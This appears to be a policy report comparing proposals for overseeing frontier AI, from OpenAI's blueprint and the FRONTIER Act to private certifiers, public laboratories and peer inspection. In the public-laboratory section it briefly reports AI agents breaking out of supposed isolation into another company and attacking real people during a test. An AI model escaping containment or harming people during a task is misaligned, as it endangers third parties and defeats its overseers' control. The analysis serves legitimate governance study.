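OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on 2 June 2026, proposes a legal duty for developers to submit their most capable models for evaluation before public release. The duty would begin once the institute had enough staff and equipment. The institute could recommend changes but could not block a release. The developer would publish the findings and explain what it had done about them.

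Congress would fund the institute, and large developers would pay for yearly outside audits. Private assessors certified by the institute would also periodically examine developers and their models, including models used only internally. The assessors would give priority to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems. Congress would then override state laws that cover the same risks.

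The institute would have a legal deadline for each evaluation, and if it missed the deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Suppose the institute has two teams that each need 30 days per model, so it can evaluate about 24 models a year. If developers submit 36, a third will reach the public without a finished evaluation. A developer that expects a bad result can also submit its model in the busiest month, when the institute is most likely to miss the deadline.

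OpenAI has a lot to gain from this plan. It would face one set of rules instead of several, and no official could stop a launch. Federal agencies would also stop using frontier models that had not undergone a recognised evaluation, which could shut out competitors that found the process too expensive. But parts of the plan go against the company's interests, such as its call for more public scrutiny of OpenAI's internal models and its opposition to blanket protection from lawsuits.

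Khan (2026) examined the blueprint clause by clause in a commentary, also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. She argued that a "mandatory" evaluation that cannot block a release is closer to advice. Publishing the findings may embarrass a company, and victims may sue it later, but neither would undo a catastrophe.

She also pointed out that there is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement or loss of control, two of the main risks the blueprint covers. The institute would develop the measurements with the companies, using data they supply. Whoever shapes those measurements largely decides which models count as dangerous, regardless of the law's wording. If Congress cancelled state laws before the federal tests were ready, developers might temporarily face neither state laws nor federal tests.

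The best argument for the deadline is that without it, an underfunded or hostile agency could hold a model back indefinitely. After the suspension of Fable 5, developers have good reason to worry about that. Khan accepts that not wanting one government censor to control releases is legitimate, but she suggests that a missed deadline could lead to a short extension instead of automatic permission. This seems better, because a company would lose a few weeks at most and the institute would have a chance to finish.

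Eight days after OpenAI published its plan, Anthropic published one that Khan compares to aircraft certification. Under Anthropic's plan, the government could block or reverse a deployment that failed its tests. This would give test results much more force, but alignment tests are not good enough to justify a ban.

### The bills in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released their own plan in the same week as OpenAI. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026) describes their Great American AI Act as a 269-page draft for public comment. Khan reads the draft as implying roughly $100 million a year for the institute. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that it would also have required audits of leading developers twice a year.

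Most of the opposition was to a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a letter in which 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that the technology industry would use the freeze to get state measures struck down in court. The freeze would take effect whether or not the federal institute was ready. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

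On 23 July the two sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as drawn from the larger draft. The bill covers only developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), they would have to accept outside audits, report serious incidents and keep assessing catastrophic risks, with duties that vary by the developer's size.

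The bill's strongest power would belong to the Commerce Secretary. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that the Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Commerce could act even against a model that a company never planned to sell, which it could hardly do with export controls. A stated legal test would also make a suspension easier to challenge in court than the Fable 5 order was. If the flaw in Fable 5 was as minor as Anthropic claims, it probably would not have met that test. But a politician whom the president can dismiss would still make the decision.

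Neither plan had become law by 1 December 2026. None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats then won both houses of Congress in November. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that stricter state laws would survive, and Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. Trahan had published an outline but not the full text (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*).

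Obernolte still hoped to get the summer's legislation through the House before the new Congress opens on 3 January. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reports that the legislation would give the institute $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. With less than two months left before the majority changes, the next Congress will probably have to start again from Trahan's version.

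### Research centres as outside assessors

Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the NSA helps to set the classified standard for a "covered frontier model" and decides which models meet it. Suppose the threshold is a score of 50% on a set of hacking tasks, and a model scores 52%. An agency that both sets and applies the threshold could exclude the model by deciding that two of the tasks were unfair. Outsiders would not know whether the agency had corrected a mistake or done the company a favour.

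The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that the Defense Department choose a separate assessor from among the federally funded research and development centers, which are private or university-run organisations that work mainly for the government under long contracts. Candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and a center run by the nonprofit MITRE. The chosen center would assess the standards for evaluating models, but government agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would also publish criteria for the "trusted partners" who get early access to new models.

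These centers already work on AI and cybersecurity. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on fees from developers, and the government would pay them. One objection is that adding another assessor takes time and money, while government access lasts at most 30 days. The Federation of American Scientists replies that the centers already have contracts, secure buildings and technical staff, which should keep the extra cost manageable.

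That reply doesn't address a second problem, which is that the Defense Department would be paying a contractor to check one of its own agencies, the NSA. A center that depends on the department for most of its income may hesitate to call the NSA's standard badly designed. It could still catch honest technical errors, which are probably more common than deliberate favours. But the plan would not help if a developer declined to take part, and it covers only hacking ability.

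### Private certifiers under public oversight

A government could also license private certifiers and let them do the testing. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposed protecting developers from some lawsuits if they submit to such certifiers. Dean Ball wrote the paper before he joined OpenAI, which could benefit from this protection.

His system would work in four steps:

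1. A legislature creates a commission, which licenses several private certifiers after checking their expertise and their independence from industry.
2. A developer that wants certification chooses one of them.
3. The certifier publishes safety and security standards and audits the developer once a year.
4. While it remains certified, the developer is protected from claims for injury or damage that arise from other people's misuse of its models.

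A developer would lose this protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The protection also would not cover harm from the developer's own use of a model, so Hugging Face could still have sued OpenAI over the July 2026 attack. The public would pay for the commission, and developers would presumably pay the certifiers, since Ball expects certifiers to compete partly on cost.

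Ball argues that courts are a poor place to write the first safety standards. Judges and juries lack technical expertise, and only about half of the money awarded in American injury cases reaches the victims. He also compares AI to the telephone system, where people who lose money to phone fraud can't sue the phone company.

The comparison is flawed because a developer can train a model to refuse a dangerous request, whereas a phone company can't train its network to refuse a fraudster's call. Protection from lawsuits also removes one of the few ways to make a developer pay for harm to strangers, including harm from misuse such as biological attacks. Ball answers that developers must earn the protection by meeting a higher standard of care, and that legislators could limit it. For example, they could withdraw it when damage exceeds $500 million, or have courts presume that a certified developer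 took reasonable care unless a victim proves otherwise. That presumption seems better for the public, although some developers might then decide that certification wasn't worth the trouble.

A state can try this without waiting for Congress. The early version of California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, was a plan of this kind. The attorney general would have licensed private certifiers, and certified developers would have had a defence in some lawsuits over injury or damage. Such a defence protects a company less than full immunity would, because the company still has to argue it in court.

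### How developers could shop for an easy certifier

Developers that choose their own certifier have a reason to pick a lenient one, which gives certifiers that need customers a reason to be lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage bonds, and the agencies gave top ratings to many bonds that later failed.

Ball proposes to prevent this with collective punishment. If the commission found a certifier negligent, it could revoke the certifier's licence, and every developer that used the certifier would lose its legal protection. A careful company would then want to avoid a certifier known for careless customers.

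This works only if the threat of losing protection is large enough. Suppose a developer would spend $20 million a year to meet a strict certifier's demands and $5 million to meet a lenient one's. The strict certifier has a 1% chance of losing its licence in a given year, and the lenient one has a 5% chance. If losing protection as a result would cost the developer $200 million, its expected yearly cost is $22 million with the strict certifier and $15 million with the lenient one. The strict certifier is cheaper only if the loss would exceed $375 million.

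The commission might also hesitate to revoke a certifier's licence. If one certifier had approved four of the five largest developers, revoking its licence would expose all four to lawsuits, including those that had done nothing wrong. Ball calls the measure a blunt instrument and intends it for serious misconduct, so a certifier that was only somewhat too lenient would probably keep its licence.

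Taking the choice away from the developer is more promising. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories had to hire their own pollution auditors. These auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. The auditors became more truthful, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the researchers made these changes together, the experiment can't show which mattered most.

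AI certification could copy all of these changes. The Federation of American Scientists has also published a proposal for a clearinghouse that would match auditors to audits. Khan, though, questions whether a private market is needed when there are so few frontier developers. Such markets are useful when there is too much work for the government. If there are only about five developers to assess, public staff might start sooner and would be easier to keep independent.

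### A public laboratory that trains models

A public laboratory could train its own models in pairs and apply a safety method to only one model in each pair. Developers seldom make this comparison possible. At an assumed $2 million per model, 20 pairs would cost $80 million, which a well-funded institute could afford. The results might not hold for much larger commercial models, but researchers anywhere could check them.

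The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023), a blog post by Samuel Hammond, proposes that the federal government build data centres with no outside network connection and spend several billion dollars training models more powerful than companies could yet afford to train. Researchers would learn what such models could do years before similar models reached the market. They could also deliberately train models to behave badly and test which methods detected or corrected the behaviour. This work would have little commercial value for a company and might be too risky for one to attempt.

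Hammond would sort AI research into three levels of risk. Companies could continue low-risk work freely, and this would include almost all existing products. For medium-risk work, they would have to disclose their plans in confidence and accept tests and audits. They could do the riskiest training only in government data centres under official supervision, and the government would compel the leading companies to cooperate on safety research.

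Hammond accepts that a laboratory like this might create the danger it was meant to study, an uncontrollable system. He would rather find out under controlled conditions, where researchers might catch the problem and have solid evidence for stopping. His argument depends on the controls working. Since he wrote, OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents have broken into another company, and UK AISI's agents have attacked real people during a test. A physically disconnected data centre should contain AI systems better than either of those set-ups, but its staff would still have to move data in and out and could make mistakes.

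Hammond's budget would also buy less now. He compared it with an upper estimate of $200 million for training GPT-4, and companies spend much more on their largest models today. The modest laboratory with paired models is therefore the better first investment, because it can learn something the companies haven't published without having to beat them.

### A single state-run project

The government could go further and take over the development of the most advanced AI. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can match people in all kinds of mental work. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considers how to make such a project less dangerous, without taking a position on whether it is a good idea.

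Taxpayers would fund the project, and the president might use the Defense Production Act to make companies accept government contracts and to control the supply of computing power. Other developers might then be unable to train frontier models. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act allows this.

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven safety features, several of which would make the project easier to stop. Technical staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause. The project would need a safety case to continue past each checkpoint. Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal authority to reject new training runs. A separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe, so that the people managing the risks didn't evaluate their own work.

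Bad news would also have to be reported quickly, so the paper suggests copying CRITIC, an American system for urgent intelligence reports. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Staff who disagreed with a decision would be able to object formally and anonymously through a representative.

The main objection is that the state would be inspecting itself. A government racing a foreign rival would have strong reasons to call its own model safe, and it could classify any evidence that the model was dangerous. The United States had a similar conflict with the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split the agency in 1974. A board with legal authority would be the best protection, but only if its members were willing to stop a project that the president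 wanted. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a careless project could harm national security more than leaving development to companies would.

### Inspection by other companies

Frontier developers could inspect one another, as American nuclear operators do through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Suppose six developers set up a similar body and paid for it through membership fees. Every six months, a team with engineers from several members would spend two weeks at one company. They would read incident reports, watch staff run a test and check whether the company had fixed the faults found on the last visit. They would then give the company a grade that the other members' chief executives could see.

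The inspectors, engineers from rival developers, would know the work better than almost any government tester, and they would bring good ideas back to their own companies. An engineer who had seen a rival's system for stopping runaway agents could suggest a similar one the next week. Few other designs would spread unpublished methods so directly.

Getting AI companies to accept the same openness is the main obstacle. Nuclear operators in 1979 mostly sold electricity in their own areas, so they lost little by showing each other their control rooms, but an inspector at an AI company could learn something very valuable to a rival. Competition law is another obstacle, and OpenAI has asked for legal certainty so that developers can share threat information, test methods and lessons from incidents.

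The body could limit inspections to subjects such as test isolation, weight security and incident response, which companies have less reason to hide from each other than their training methods. It could also employ permanent inspectors and borrow engineers only for particular questions. Like nuclear operators, AI companies have some common interest in each other's safety.

But a company could ignore a bad grade. INPO's experience at Peach Bottom suggests that criticism from other companies is much more effective when a regulator can close the plant. An AI version would therefore need to report serious faults to a public authority if they remain unresolved after, say, 90 days. Some companies would probably refuse to join on those terms.

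### Shared international standards

A national institute's methods could also spread through common international standards. Helping to write these standards would cost an institute much less than a new laboratory, but would take more staff than most institutes have for this work. In *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, Fort (2024) compares three groups of countries that could write the standards and rates each on speed, legitimacy and technical expertise.

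| Group | Speed | Legitimacy | Expertise | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration, ten countries and the EU | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds and test methods |
| The US and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| Members of the existing international standards bodies | Low | High | Low | Common terms and technical compatibility |

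Institutes in the first group would write the standards themselves. Their countries are broadly friendly and could agree fairly quickly, but China and others might reject rules they did not help write. In the second group, the American institute would negotiate with a Chinese counterpart, and both would need strong political support. Such negotiations have probably become harder since 2024, because the American institute must now also compare American models with those of adversaries.

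In the third group, institutes would mostly advise their country's delegates to a joint committee of ISO and the IEC, the two main international standards organisations. In 2024 the committee had 39 participating members and had published 31 AI standards. It normally revises a standard only every five years, which is slow for AI. Many delegates lack deep knowledge of AI and rely on companies in their own countries for advice. Fort thinks institutes could reduce the industry's influence by becoming the delegates' main technical advisers.

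No single group is fast, widely accepted and expert, so Fort recommends using all three for different purposes. The friendly countries could agree on a test method within months and then submit it to the ISO committee. This is a sensible response to the slow formal process, though countries that join late may resent being asked to approve finished work. Developers could still ignore the result, because such standards are voluntary until a law or contract requires them.

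### The designs compared

The ratings below are judgments, and they assume that each design gets the money and legal changes it requires. "Spread" means how well a design would get safety methods to developers, and "power" means how much power it would give an institute over a developer that doesn't want to adopt them.

| Design | Access | Testing | Spread | Power | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
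| CAISI+ | Medium: secure site for weights, but companies must agree | Strong: more staff, chips and classified knowledge | Medium: funds and shares research, but adoption is voluntary | Weak: new powers only under study | Medium: five-year legal mandate, but the director serves the president |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Strong: the law requires evaluation before release | Medium: deadlines may cut tests short | Medium: developers must publish their response to findings | Weak: a developer can release against advice | Medium: public money, but companies help design the tests |
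| FRONTIER Act, July version | Medium: auditors can examine the largest developers | Medium: few qualified auditors exist yet | Medium: common duties, but no particular methods | Strong: the Commerce Secretary can suspend a model | Weak: one political appointee decides |
| Federally funded research centers | Weak: developers can decline to take part | Medium: skilled staff, but only for hacking ability | Weak: most results would stay classified | Weak: the executive order is voluntary | Medium: no developer funding, but the Defense Department pays |
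| Private certifiers | Medium: only developers that opt in open their doors | Medium: competition could improve tests or weaken them | Medium: legal protection rewards adoption | Weak: a developer can stay out | Weak: developers choose their certifier |
| Public laboratory, Hammond's version | Strong: it owns the models it studies | Strong: it can train copies with and without a method | Medium: findings may not carry over to commercial models | Strong: companies must do the riskiest training there | Medium: public money, but company staff help to run it |
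| State-run project | Strong: the government controls everything | Medium: full information, but a motive to pass its own model | Weak: secrecy would keep methods inside | Strong: rivals may be unable to train frontier models | Weak: the builder is also the judge |
| Peer inspection | Medium: members would still guard training secrets | Medium: expert inspectors, but little classified knowledge | Strong: inspectors take methods home | Weak: a bad grade has little force without a regulator | Weak: companies pay for the body and grade each other |
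| International standards | Weak: a standard gives no right to test | Medium: results become comparable, but methods date quickly | Medium: wide reach, but slow | Weak: voluntary until a law or contract requires them | Medium: many governments take part, but companies advise delegates |
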